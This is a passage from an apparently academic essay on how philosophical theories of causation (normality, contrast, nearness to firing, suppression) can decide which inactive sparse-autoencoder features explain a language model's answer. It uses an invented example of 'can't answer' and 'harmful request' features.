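Halpern and Hitchcock's definition lets us set other variables to values they didn't have, so we can put K in the group W and turn it off. If we also turn A on, the model apologises, and the resulting state, which has a share of 0.592, is more normal than the actual one. Condition 2(b) requires that the model still answer with both A and K off. It does, because the gap is then 3, so A's inactivity is a cause of the answer.

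K is also a cause, because turning it off makes A come on without further intervention. This produces the same state, which has a share of 0.592. Since K and A have the same best witness, they are equally good causes. H isn't a cause, because it is on in only 2 per cent of prompts, so no state with H on can have a share above 0.02. The same argument excludes P.

Halpern's modified definition, from 2015, gives a different result because it drops condition 2(b) and requires the variables in W to keep their actual values. K then has to stay on when we switch A on, so the only available state is the one with a share of 0.008. If we add the normality requirement, A's inactivity isn't a cause, but K still is, because A's own equation turns it on when K is off. A's inactivity can't be part of a joint cause with K either, because K alone is enough and condition 3 excludes the larger set.

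| Definition, with frequency as normality | K | A's inactivity | H's inactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Hitchcock, W may take other values | cause | cause | not a cause |
| Modified definition, W keeps its actual values | cause | not a cause | not a cause |

With the modified definition, an explanation would include the feature for known names but not the apology that feature suppressed. The explanation would be correct but incomplete, because it would omit the part of the Haiku circuit that attribution graphs also leave out.

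The result for A depends on K affecting the output only through A. Suppose K also helps the model recall the fact, so that each unit of K adds 1 to the gap, which now starts at −1 instead of 3. The gap on the original prompt is still 3. But with both K and A off, it is −1 and the model apologises. Condition 2(b) now fails, so A's inactivity isn't a cause on Halpern and Hitchcock's definition either. In real models, features for a familiar name may well both suppress the apology and help to retrieve the answer, so cases where they act only through A may be rare.

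### Problems with frequency

Allowing other variables to change creates a more serious problem. Suppose that the original prompt also contains a misspelling, and that a feature T, active on one prompt in a thousand, responds to it without affecting the gap. If T and H occur independently of the other features, the actual state, with K and T on and A and H off, has a share of about 0.0004. The state with T off and H on instead has a share of about 0.008, 20 times higher, and in that state the model apologises. With both T and H off, it still answers. All the conditions are therefore satisfied, and the misspelling makes H's inactivity a cause of the answer.

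In a real dictionary, almost every prompt would activate some rare feature that has little effect on the output, so researchers could use the same trick for H, P and thousands of other features. Halpern's hospital example has the same weakness if we combine his numerical ranks with Halpern and Hitchcock's definition. We can change the doctor responsible for Billy to doctor 2, and then doctor 2's omission is also a cause.

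The modified definition avoids this because T has to stay on. Halpern and Hitchcock's own ordering, which isn't based on frequency, also avoids it. Under that ordering, turning T off makes one variable more typical and turning H on makes another less typical, so we can't compare the resulting state with the actual one, and H's inactivity isn't a cause.

When one variable depends on another, Halpern and Hitchcock say we should ask how typical the dependence is, as well as how typical the value is. This matters for A, which is on for 60 per cent of prompts but normally off when K is on. Because of that dependence, the state with K and A both on is less normal than the actual state. If we looked only at values, it would be more normal, and A's inactivity would be a cause even with K held fixed. With the dependence included, the ordering agrees with the frequencies about A and also excludes H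 in the case of the misspelling.

This success depends on K being off more often than on. Suppose users mostly ask about people the model knows, so that K is on for 60 per cent of prompts, and that A is on about as often as before both when K is on and when K is off. The actual state then has a share of 0.588, and the state with K off and A on has about 0.395. Neither K's activity nor A's inactivity is then a cause on either definition, so the result depends on what other users ask, as it did with the statistical norm. The ordering by typical values gives the same result, because K's typical value is now on. The result changes when K is on for about half of the prompts.

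A ranking is also hard to write out in practice, because it covers whole states and their number grows very quickly with the number of variables. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, calculate that five two-valued variables have 32 states, which can be strictly ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. For 50 such variables, they estimate that storing a full model would take roughly 50 × 2⁵⁰ bits. They suggest assuming that variables normally obey their equations and listing only the exceptions.

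That suggestion would save storage for a sparse dictionary, but frequencies would still be hard to use. A typical token has 235 of 30 million features active, so its exact combination would probably never recur, and nearly every state would have a share of zero. Researchers would have to choose a few features, such as K and A, before ranking anything, even though the ranking was largely supposed to make that choice for them.

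### The case against defaults

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue in *Cause without Default* (2017) that causal models don't need defaults. They think the cases that seem to require defaults involve badly chosen models. They attribute the effect of norms on people's causal judgments to general biases in how people think about alternatives, so they think these judgments don't show that norms are part of causation. They also object that it is unclear what makes a value the default. Nappo's *Causal Models and Default* (2016) also criticises Halpern's argument for adding a normality ordering.

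Halpern and Hitchcock accept part of the point about badly chosen models. They note that adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison handles the antidote case without any ranking. With that variable, the antidote wasn't a cause under the 2005 definition, because there was no poison to neutralise. They call this solution "arguably preferable".

A more detailed model doesn't help in the same way for sparse features. Even if we added variables for everything that raises or lowers A's pre-activation or might activate H, the answer would still depend on H's inactivity, and in the 2005 definition that dependence is enough for causation. The only way to stop H's inactivity from being a cause is to leave H out of the model.

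Defenders of well-chosen causal models can justify leaving H out by a common requirement that variables represent only possibilities worth taking seriously. When the question is about a famous athlete, a harmful request isn't such a possibility. But it isn't clear how this differs from saying that H's default is zero. Researchers now judge what is normal when they choose variables instead of when they define a cause, and two who disagree would still list different causes. Blanchard and Schaffer could reply that everyone has to choose variables anyway, so it is better to make such judgments only there.

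That reply is stronger for ordinary stories than for dictionaries. A philosopher who describes a dying plant can leave out the Queen, but a dictionary's variables come from training, so H is included whether or not anyone takes it seriously. Halpern similarly observes that the omissions of the other 99 doctors in his hospital example are no problem if the model has no variables for them, but that we may need those variables because these doctors have patients of their own.

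Halpern and Hitchcock agree that the equations describe an objective structure and that normality doesn't change which counterfactuals are true. They think that actual cause is a more specialised notion, used after the event to assign responsibility, and they accept that it is partly subjective. They therefore see bias in judgments about actual causes as part of the notion's purpose rather than an error. The dispute is largely about the word "cause", because both sides accept that the answer depends on A and H.

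Their response to the charge of unclarity is less satisfying. They admit that typicality, statistical frequency, moral rules and proper functioning might look like a mixed collection, but say that these are intertwined and that people often substitute one for another. They add that a choice of defaults can be rationally criticized, as when a lawyer has to defend one in court. For A, a researcher can defend a default of "on" by pointing to the features that raise A in ordinary conversations. But the hardest decision is whether a familiar name belongs to the background, and calling this a choice of default doesn't make it easier.

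### Computing actual causes for a network

The definitions also take a lot of computation to apply. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* uses the modified definition, without normality, to find every cause of a small network's prediction. The possible causes are the network's inputs, not its internal features, and these inputs are yes-or-no facts linked by known causal rules.

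In its main example, a bank's network rates a loan applicant as high risk. High expenses are a cause by themselves. Negative cash flow is a cause only if the applicant's lack of unsecured debt is held fixed. Otherwise, removing the negative cash flow would also change whether the applicant has unsecured debt, and the rating would stay the same.

Searching for such cases is slow because each variable can be part of the proposed cause, stay fixed at its actual value, or follow its equation, so the number of combinations for n variables grows roughly as 3ⁿ. The method rules out many combinations at once by calculating limits on the network's output. With 180 seconds per prediction, it finished every run with up to 28 variables, two-thirds of the runs with 30, and none with 34 or more. Checking all combinations one at a time worked only up to 20 variables.

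The study also applied the method to a network that flags households in a US food-assistance programme for review. The method took a median of 4.6 seconds per household and found a median of 23 causes, so even where exact computation is possible, someone still has to choose which causes to report. Exact computation is infeasible for a language model, because the 235 features active on a typical token already give about 10¹¹² combinations, without counting inactive features.

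Most of this computation comes from considering every set of features and every choice of what to hold fixed. Researchers can avoid it if they only want to test single features. Switching on A with K fixed, and again with K off, takes two reruns of the model.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the full search with random sampling. The exact definition requires that the outcome depend on the cause under at least one choice of variables to hold fixed. Their method estimates how often the outcome depends on the cause when that choice is random, and gives each possible cause a score. They applied it to a deployed model trained on millions of data points.

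In one example, a bank checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without checking it. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. But if we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check, being a man would have got her the loan, so her gender was a cause of the rejection.

Under certain conditions, a variable's score is positive exactly when the variable is an actual cause. Sampling can miss a cause that shows up only under a rare combination of values, and in the worst case it can take as long as the full search. The analyst also has to choose a distribution to draw alternative values from, which raises the question of defaults again.

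Part of the score measures whether changing a feature would change the output, and we can calculate a simple version of it for the invented example. If we hold K at 4 and replace A's value with one drawn at random from all assistant prompts, the new value is 6 and the model apologises about 59 per cent of the time. Replacing H's value in the same way produces an apology 2 per cent of the time, replacing P's 1 per cent of the time, and replacing G's never.

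If we instead draw replacement values from prompts where K is active, A's value never exceeds 1.5, so the model always answers. If harmful requests are as common among those prompts as elsewhere, replacing H's value still produces an apology 2 per cent of the time, so H now scores higher than A.

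## Citing the features that a comparison prompt switches on

In the random-replacement test, either A or H can score higher, depending on which prompts supply the replacement values. A researcher can choose one comparison prompt and make it part of the claim, instead of looking for the right set of prompts. The claim is then that the model answered this prompt, rather than apologising as it did on the comparison prompt, because A was inactive on this prompt and active on the comparison prompt. Interpretability researchers already work this way when they run prompts in pairs, and some philosophers think causation itself involves this kind of comparison.

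### One thing rather than another

Most theories treat causation as a relation between a cause and an effect. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer gives it four places. Botterill and Lavelle quote the formula from his 2005 paper:

c rather than C* causes e rather than E*

Here c and e are actual events, and C* and E* are sets of alternatives to them. The gardener's napping rather than watering the flowers caused them to wilt rather than blossom. His napping rather than watching the news did not cause the wilting, because the flowers would have wilted either way. Schaffer takes "the gardener's not watering" to refer to the nap, an actual event, and the negative wording to indicate the alternative, watering.

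The formula suits features well because the alternatives to a feature's activation are numbers. A being 0 rather than 6 caused the model to answer rather than apologise, but A being 0 rather than 1.5 did not, because a value of 1.5 would have reduced the gap only from 3 to 1.5.

Botterill and Lavelle object to Schaffer's idea that an absence gets its causal force from a connection that would have existed, such as the one between watering and blossoming. Their example is Albert Alexander, a policeman who improved after an injection of penicillin in 1941 but died when supplies ran out. Anyone trying to save him without penicillin would have had to act on the bacteria multiplying in his body. Likewise, a researcher who wants to stop the answer while leaving A at zero has to act on the features that promote the answer. The objection is about where the causal process takes place, and it can be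 right without changing which absence we cite.

Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, adapt a rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton to choose which absence to cite. Under this rule, we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause that is present in one history and missing from the other. They add that we can reverse any such explanation. If one person on a beach swims out to help someone in difficulty because she is confident in the water, another may stay ashore because he lacks that confidence. Similarly, if feature A's activity explains why the model apologised about an unknown name, A's inactivity explains why it didn't apologise about a famous one.

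But contrast alone doesn't exclude the Queen as a cause. *Contrastive Causation* (2015), a set of lecture slides, points out that her doing queenly things rather than watering the plants also fits the formula. By the same reasoning, the lecturer's eating a full English breakfast rather than poisoned porridge would count as a cause of his giving the talk. H's being 0 rather than 6 fits the formula as well as A's contrast does, so the theory also needs a rule for which alternatives are allowed.

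### Factors that actually vary

One such rule admits only alternatives that occur among the cases we are comparing. It comes from the philosophy of biology. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) asks why geneticists single out genes when the rest of the cell is just as necessary. According to *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, he answers that a variable matters to an explanation if its actual variation in a population makes a difference to the trait. Waters calls such a variable an actual difference maker.

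Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, describes Waters's example of fruit flies bred to study eye colour. Many changes inside a fly could alter its eye colour, but only one gene varied in the experimental population, and that variation fully explained the differences in colour. The gene was an actual difference maker, and the other factors were only potential ones. *Causal Specificity Biological Possibility and Non parity* applies the distinction to tRNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins. Intervening on tRNA might change a protein's sequence, but tRNA usually doesn't vary between individuals, so it doesn't explain why their proteins differ.

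Across a set of harmless questions about people, H is like tRNA. Switching it on would change the output, but it is zero on every prompt, so it can't explain why the model answered some questions and not others. This rule applies to populations of two or more prompts.

### Patching in a value from the second prompt

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned the pairing of prompts into a method for sparse autoencoders. They worked with Pythia-70M, a small open model, and tested whether it chose the right form of a verb. One pair is "The teacher" and "The teachers". The measure m is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". For each feature a, they define the indirect effect as

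IE = m(original prompt, with do(a = a′)) − m(original prompt)

where a′ is the feature's value on the comparison prompt. This intervention is called patching. The researcher runs the original prompt, replaces one feature's value with the one from the other run, and lets everything downstream respond.

Rerunning the model for every feature takes too long, so there is also an approximation:

IE ≈ (slope of m with respect to a, on the original prompt) × (a′ − a)

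The slope is how much m changes per unit increase in the feature's activation. Two forward runs and one backward pass give the estimate for every feature at once.

An inactive feature still has a slope, because the calculation uses its decoder direction, not its value. If the feature is 0 on the original prompt and 6 on the comparison prompt, its score is the slope times 6. An attribution graph would multiply the slope by the original value and get zero. If the feature is inactive on both prompts, a′ − a is zero, so its score is zero even if switching it on would strongly affect the output.

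Citing only features that a comparison prompt switches on greatly reduces the number of candidates. In the largest Haiku dictionary, a comparison prompt can activate only about 235 previously inactive features per token. The comparison prompt also determines how strongly to switch on each feature. A researcher who sets the bridge feature G to 31 can count it as a cause only if some comparison prompt raises it that high.

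Marks and colleagues keep the features whose scores pass a threshold and then score the connections between them. When they set everything outside the circuit to its average value, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on verb agreement, while about 1,500 ordinary neurons accounted for only half. This supports the circuits as a whole, but the test doesn't separate features that were already active from those that only the comparison prompt activated.

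The approximation was generally accurate but too low in the model's earliest layers. To correct this, Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, a slower version that takes the slope at ten points between the two values.

In later work, the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues need only one prompt but omit inactive features, while Che and Li kept the pair of prompts and reran the model instead of estimating each feature's effect. They found low scores for Gemma's unknown-entity feature, which suggests that a feature can differ consistently between two prompts without contributing much to the difference in output.

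### The unknown name as a comparison

In the invented example, the natural comparison is the same question about someone unfamiliar to the model. K is then 0, A rises to 6 and the gap is −3, so the model outputs an apology. H, P and G are zero on both prompts. The table shows how the original gap of 3 changes when a researcher patches in each value.

| Feature | Famous name | Unknown name | Actual change in the gap | Estimate from the slope |
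|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 6 | −6 | −6 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is the only inactive feature with a score, so it is the only absence we cite. It scores 1 on Che and Li's scale because patching it changes the gap by 6, the same amount as changing the whole prompt. K also scores 1, but the two effects don't add up to 12 because A and K are two steps in the same chain.

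The estimate for K is wrong. At K = 4, A's pre-activation is 0, well below its threshold of 1, so a small change in K doesn't affect the gap and the slope is zero. Averaging the slope over ten points between 0 and 4 mostly fixes this. The slope is 1.5 at nine of them and zero at the tenth, which gives an estimate of −5.4.

The connection from K to A is harder to recover. Marks and colleagues calculate it from slopes on the original prompt, where the slope of A with respect to K is zero. Even with a comparison prompt, the method therefore finds A but omits K, which kept A inactive. Swapping the prompts solves the problem in this example. A is active on the unknown name, its slope with respect to K is −1.5, and the connection scores (−1) × (−1.5) × 4 = 6. Researchers who want the whole chain should run each pair in both directions.

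### What the choice of pair decides

Suppose the researcher instead compares the first prompt with a harmful request that mentions the same famous person. K is still 4 and A is still 0, but H rises to 6 and the model apologises. Patching now gives H a score of −6 and A a score of 0.

| Comparison prompt | Inactive feature that changes | Output on that prompt | Absence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| same question, unknown name | A, from 0 to 6 | apology | A |
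| harmful request, same person | H, from 0 to 6 | apology | H |
| request for the person's private data | P, from 0 to 6 | apology | P |
| question about a bridge named after the person | G, from 0 to 8 | answer | none |

Waters grants that our interests determine which effect we study, but holds that the facts then determine its cause. Northcott replies that choosing a population not only specifies the effect but also limits the available alternatives to the cause. Northcott is right about prompt pairs, because the first three have the same contrast in output, an answer rather than an apology, yet each leads us to cite a different absence as the cause.

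A more precise description of the output would help a little. "I can't find a record of that person" and "I can't help with that" are different apologies, and only the unknown name leads to the first. But both begin with "I", so a measure based on the first word would miss the difference. A researcher who wants to use the output to help choose which inactive feature to cite has to measure more of the text.

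The dependence on the pair is a defect if we want the rule to identify the one absence that caused the answer, whatever anyone was asking, because A and H remain tied. Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, argue against Schaffer's view that the truth of a causal claim varies with context. If they are right, using a different comparison prompt can't change whether H's inactivity is a cause.

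The rule works better as a way of stating a claim. In an example from *Contrastive Causation*, a captain shouts "fire" to a trainee assassin, and the victim hears the shout, ducks and survives. The shout saved him compared with a silent signal, but not compared with no order. People who disagree about whether the shout saved him may have different alternatives in mind. Similarly, a researcher who cites A and another who cites H can both be right if each names the comparison prompt. Anyone can then run the original and comparison prompts to check the result, which is harder to do with a claim about what is normal.

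The rule doesn't explain why almost everyone would compare the famous name with an unknown one. Lavelle and colleagues face the same question about a houseplant that dies because its owner, Daisy, neglected it. They say the assumed alternative is a living plant that Daisy looks after without outside help. That excludes the Queen's failure to water the plant as a cause, but only because the alternative already assumes whose job it is to water it. A researcher who chooses an unknown name may likewise be relying on an idea of what the "can't answer" features are for. So norms can still influence the choice, although the reader can now see what the researcher chose.

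Using several comparison prompts doesn't remove the problem, and it can create another. In *Causation and contrast classes*, Northcott argues that a contrastive claim is well defined only if all the alternatives to the cause would have led to the alternative effect, or none would. Suppose half the comparison names are unknown, with A at 6, and half are slightly familiar, with A at 1.5. Patching in 6 produces an apology and patching in 1.5 doesn't, so the claim that A's inactivity caused the answer rather than an apology is not well defined. Averaging hides this, because the mean effect of −3.75 is enough to overturn a gap of 3 even though half the patches leave the answer in place.

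### Explaining an output the model didn't give

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses comparison inputs on a larger scale to study neurons in image classifiers that become more active when something is missing from an image. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires a negative weight from the concept and something else that raises the neuron's activation, which is also how K and A are connected.

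Standard attribution methods explain a model's predicted class by what is in the image. If a model recognises an Irish setter partly because there is no spaniel's snout, attribution on a picture of a setter won't show this. Hesse and colleagues therefore also calculate the attribution for "Irish setter" on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. A spaniel's snout in one of those images should receive a negative score.

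They tested the underlying idea on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron or channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted the patch that activated it least into a corner of each. In the VGG19 network, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94. A random patch lowered it only to 2.68, so the drop doesn't come merely from damaging the image.

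Another experiment shows why such absences matter. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a colourful patch. Penalising the network for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion raised its accuracy on pictures without patches from 51 to 77 per cent, but it still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising that as well raised accuracy to 81 per cent, the same as a network trained on unbiased pictures. When they put patches on the malignant lesions instead, the network trained with both penalties identified only 43 per cent of them, so some bias remained.

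Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work, but the idea carries over easily to the invented example. On the unknown-name prompt, a researcher would draw the attribution graph for the answer instead of the apology the model gave. A is active there, so its edge to the answer's side of the gap is 6 × (−1) = −6. The same edge was zero in the graph for the famous name.

Running many other prompts would also reveal H and P, with edges of −6 and −4.8 on the prompts that activate them. This helps identify what can block an answer in general, but not which absence to cite for this output. Averaging over all assistant prompts would rank A first, as average ablation did, but only because A is active more often. Hesse and colleagues also warn that negative scores can be noise, and their debiasing experiment took about twice as much computation.

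Comparison pairs are also not enough on their own because swapping one piece of content for another both removes and adds something, so it is hard to tell which change affected the output. For example, replacing a famous name with an unknown one activates feature A but also removes everything the model knows about the famous person. Patching one feature at a time separates these effects, provided that the dictionary represents them as different features.

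### Without a comparison prompt

The method needs someone to supply the second prompt. When Marks and colleagues have only one input, as when they produce thousands of circuits for automatically discovered behaviours, they use zero as the comparison value, so every inactive feature scores 0 − 0 = 0. The version of the method that needs no hypothesis from the researcher therefore cannot cite an inactive feature as a cause.

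Lavelle and colleagues would accept something like this result for ordinary explanations. Lewis says that the absence of nerve gas is keeping us alive, but they reply that "why are we staying alive?" usually has no definite answer, because we could die in so many ways. If people nearby are dying of nerve gas, that contrast makes the question definite, and the absence of gas may be the right answer. On this view, the inactivity of A or H can't explain why the model answered until the question includes a contrast.

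Software could generate comparison prompts at random, but the result would again depend on frequency. Most random comparisons would favour A for the same reason that the statistical norm did, and a different mix of users would change the result.

Lavelle and colleagues accept one case in which an absence counts as a cause even though nobody has asked about it. If a large meteor comes within a few degrees of a path that would have killed us but burns up in the atmosphere, they think we are alive because it didn't hit us, even if we never knew about it. The alternative matters because it nearly happened. A feature that nearly became active could matter in the same way, without a second prompt to reveal it.

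## Rules without norms: nearness to firing, suppression and level of detail

The meteor in Lavelle and colleagues' example matters because it nearly hit us, whether or not anyone expected it. Inactive features can be judged in the same way, since each has a pre-activation whose distance from the threshold shows how close the feature came to firing. A rule based on nearness needs neither a norm nor a comparison prompt. Other rules that use only the network depend on whether an active feature is suppressing the inactive one, or whether it is better to cite a whole family of features than any one of them.

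### Absences that nearly didn't happen

Bernstein, in *Omissions as Possibilities*, describes a plane that crashes because a technician skipped the safety check. The plane would also have survived if Barack Obama or Abraham Lincoln had done the check. Bernstein distinguishes these cases by how much the world would have to change for each person to do it. The technician was there and knew the procedure. Obama would have had to know that the check was due, learn how to do it and get to the airport. Lincoln would have had to do all of that and also be alive.

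On her theory, an omission combines something that actually happened, such as the technician's snack, with a possible event, the safety check, that could have happened instead. An event that didn't occur is an omission if

1. the effect would not have occurred had the event occurred, and
2. the event does occur in some possible world close to the actual one.

The theory also covers cases without people. A newspaper might report that an earthquake didn't disrupt New York's subway, but it wouldn't report that the earthquake didn't start a civil war in Manhattan, because nothing had made a civil war likely.

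Bernstein thinks omissions are causally salient but aren't causes, since a merely possible event can't act on an actual one. She thinks salience is a real relation between the actual and the possible, not just a matter of what people find interesting. Context still helps determine which possibilities count as close, and there is no sharp cut-off. If an aviation hobbyist who knew the procedure was standing by the plane, his doing the check was a closer possibility than Obama's doing it, but the theory doesn't settle whether it was close enough.

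The obvious measure of how close a feature is to firing is the gap between its threshold and its pre-activation. All the thresholds in the invented example are 1, so feature A, with a pre-activation of 0, is 1 short. The table adds two other measures: this gap divided by the feature's normal active value, and the rise in pre-activation needed to replace the answer with an apology.

| Feature | Pre-activation | Short of threshold by | Shortfall ÷ normal value | Rise needed to change the output |
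|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (can't answer) | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | more than 3 |
| H (harmful request) | −5 | 6 | 1 | more than 8 |
| P (private data) | −8 | 9 | 1.5 | more than 11.75 |
| G (bridges) | −9 | 10 | 1.25 | more than 39 |

A is nearest on every measure, so the rule gives the result we wanted without using information about other prompts. The last column most closely matches Bernstein's two conditions. If A's pre-activation had risen to 1.1, A would have been active but the model would still have answered, so the event whose absence matters is A exceeding 3.

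### Whether the distances are comparable

The raw shortfall depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose we multiply A's encoder weights, constant and threshold by ten and divide its decoder direction by ten. The dictionary then gives the same output on every prompt, but A is now 10 short of its threshold, the same as G. Dividing the shortfall by the normal active value removes this problem, since A's normal value also rises tenfold, to 60. But it also reverses the order of G and P, putting G nearer to firing.

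Another measure is the smallest change to the activation vector that would activate the feature. The quickest way to raise a pre-activation is to move the vector along the feature's encoder weights, so this distance is

(θⱼ − uⱼ) / ‖wⱼ‖

where ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of the weight vector. Rescaling the feature changes the top and bottom equally, so the distance stays the same. It is also closer to Bernstein's question of how much would have to be different. If A's weight vector has length 1 and H's has length 6, both features are at distance 1 and the rule no longer separates them.

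Nearness to firing also depends on the type of dictionary. In a dictionary with learned thresholds, such as the one for the Qwen3 models described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each feature has its own threshold. In the TopK dictionaries that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, the effective threshold is the smallest pre-activation that survives, which is the same for every feature on a token but varies between tokens. An inactive feature in a TopK dictionary can therefore get nearer to firing with no change in its own pre-activation, because an unrelated feature's pre-activation falls.

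Distance in the activations may also rank features differently from distance in the prompt. Replacing Michael Jordan's name with Michael Batkin's changes only a word or two but activates Haiku's "can't answer" features, so they are close to firing when distance is measured by changes to the prompt. Bernstein's theory doesn't specify which distance to use.

### A feature that is always close

Suppose the dictionary also contains a feature R whose threshold is 1 and whose pre-activation is about 0.9 on nearly every prompt. R lowers the gap between answer and apology by 3 per unit, so any value above the threshold would produce an apology. On the famous-name prompt, R is only 0.1 below its threshold, much nearer than A, so the rule cites it first. But the rule would also cite R first for a chemistry question or a request for a poem, as long as the model's preference for answering is no stronger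 there.

R's inactivity is worth knowing about because the model is always close to apologising, but it gives no information specific to this answer. One way to exclude R is to divide each feature's shortfall by the standard deviation of its pre-activation. If R's standard deviation is 0.02, R is five standard deviations short. If A's pre-activation is 0 whenever A is inactive, its standard deviation over assistant prompts is about 2.9, so A is only a third of a standard deviation short. This ranks A first again, but it uses the frequencies that the rule was supposed to avoid.

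Strong suppression can also push a feature so far from firing that the nearness rule ranks it too low. K lowers A's pre-activation by 1.5 per unit. If the person were so famous that K was 8 instead of 4, A's pre-activation would be −6, leaving A 7 short of firing while H is still 6 short. The rule would then cite H's inactivity ahead of A's, although K is suppressing A more strongly than before.

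Beebee objects that this kind of rule really depends on norms. Bernstein discusses a neighbour who promised to water a plant and a nosy neighbour who walks past the wilting plant every day but promised nothing. Many people blame only the first. Bernstein replies that the two possible waterings are equally close, and that norms may then help to decide who is responsible. So if P had also been 1 short, perhaps because questions about famous people resemble requests for private data, her theory would treat P and A alike. That seems right as a description of the network, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to cite only one of them.

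### How firmly the output depends on the absence

Nearness measures how easily a feature could have been active, not how firmly the output depends on it. The philosopher James Woodward calls a dependence insensitive if it would still hold under many changes in circumstances, provided the changes are not too far-fetched, and sensitive if it would not. Blanchard lists this kind of stability among the influences on people's judgments about absences.

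In the invented example, the output depends on A only if H and P are both inactive, because if either is active, the model apologises anyway. It depends on H only if P is inactive and A is below 3. Suppose that H and P occur independently of the other features and the rest of the example stays the same. On all assistant prompts, the conditions for A hold about 97 per cent of the time and those for H about 40 per cent, so the dependence on A is much less sensitive. But among prompts where K is active, the conditions hold 97 per cent of the time for A and 99 per cent for H. As with the statistical norm, the result depends on the range of prompts.

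Sensitivity and nearness can also rank features differently. R is nearer to firing than A, with a shortfall of 0.1, but its effect when barely active is so small that it would not change the output if the preference for answering were slightly stronger. Setting A to its normal value of 6 would produce an apology even if the gap began at 5.

### Searching for suppressed features

At K = 8, A is far from active, but K is still the reason it is inactive. This suggests citing an inactive feature only if an active feature is holding it below its threshold. That rule would exclude H if nothing in the prompt had begun to activate it.

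The proposal by Ameisen and colleagues to look for features "one ablation away" from being active is a way to apply this rule. They mention it in a sentence as a possible direction, but we can write it as a procedure:

1. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. For each active feature, set it to zero, rerun the model and list the features that become active.
3. Restore the active feature, switch on each listed feature at the value it reached in step 2, and see whether the output changes.

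Step 3 is needed because removing K also removes anything else that K does. Keeping K at its original value shows how much of the effect goes through A.

With attention frozen, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges, so we can predict the result of step 2 for each pair without a rerun. Removing an active feature s activates an inactive feature t if

−(aₛ × w) > θₜ − uₜ

The left side is how far s lowers t, and the right side is t's shortfall. For K and A this is 6 > 1, and at K = 8 it is 12 > 7, so the search finds A in both cases. The shortfall now matters only relative to the strength of the suppression, and both are in the units of the same feature, so the scaling problem disappears.

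The exact version doesn't take very much compute. On a ten-token prompt, the largest Haiku dictionary has about 2,350 active features, so step 2 takes about 2,350 reruns. Testing the inequality for every pair of an active and an inactive feature covers about 700 billion pairs, minus those where the active feature comes too late to affect the inactive one. Researchers could reduce this number by first working backwards from the output to find the inactive features with large effects. If one in 10,000 has such an effect, 30,000 combinations of feature and position remain, which leaves about 70 million pairs to check.

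In the invented example, removing K raises A's pre-activation to 6 and doesn't affect H, P or G. The search therefore lists only A, and switching A on at 6 with K restored produces an apology. This selects the feature we wanted and also identifies K as the feature suppressing it. The patching method found K only when the prompts were swapped.

It isn't clear that anyone has run this search on a full dictionary. The nearest published work may be Swain and Dutta's *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), which studies features involved in refusing harmful requests. They distinguish features that the input doesn't drive from features that the input drives but active features suppress. They find candidates by comparing how active each feature is on two sets of prompts, not by removing active features one at a time. They call exhaustive ablation infeasible, but they mean testing millions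 of transcoder features, whereas Ameisen and colleagues' search would remove only the active ones.

Swain and Dutta measure how strongly the input drives a feature by taking the dot product of its encoder weights and the model's activation vector, which already includes the effects of earlier suppressors. In the invented example, with no constant term, A would score 0 at K = 4 and −6 at K = 8. They call a feature suppressed only if its score is positive, so A would not count in either case. Their definition suits features that are close to firing despite their suppressors, while the one-ablation search would also find features that suppressors keep far from firing.

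### What a low pre-activation doesn't show

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "suppressed" differently, for inactive features whose pre-activation is sufficiently negative. It calls a feature "not emitted" if its encoder direction is roughly at right angles to the activation vector, which gives a pre-activation near zero. Learned thresholds supply a scale for this distinction. For dictionaries without them, the paper uses 0.1, which it calls a pragmatic choice.

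This classification would label A "not emitted" and H, P and G "suppressed", the opposite of what we need. A's pre-activation is 0 because an excitation of 6 and a suppression of 6 cancel out, which the total doesn't show. It is reasonable for the paper to sort features by geometry, but a researcher who used its labels to explain an answer would cite the wrong inactive features.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, separate the two parts of the total. They study image classifiers and ask, for example, what stops a feature for bananas from responding to a duck's bill. The images that lower a feature most are often unhelpful. For features in the network's first layer, people in an experiment could predict these images from the ones that raise the feature most, but they could not do so for later layers. The difference between a slightly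 negative value and a very negative one also has no effect on the network, since both become zero.

Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for images that both excite and inhibit the same feature. For each image, they sum the positive and negative contributions to the feature separately, then pick images where both sums are large but the feature ends up just below zero. Without the inhibition, the feature would wrongly respond. A is in the same position on the famous-name prompt, where its positive and negative contributions are 6 each. If H is inactive only because of its constant, its positive and negative contributions from other features are both zero.

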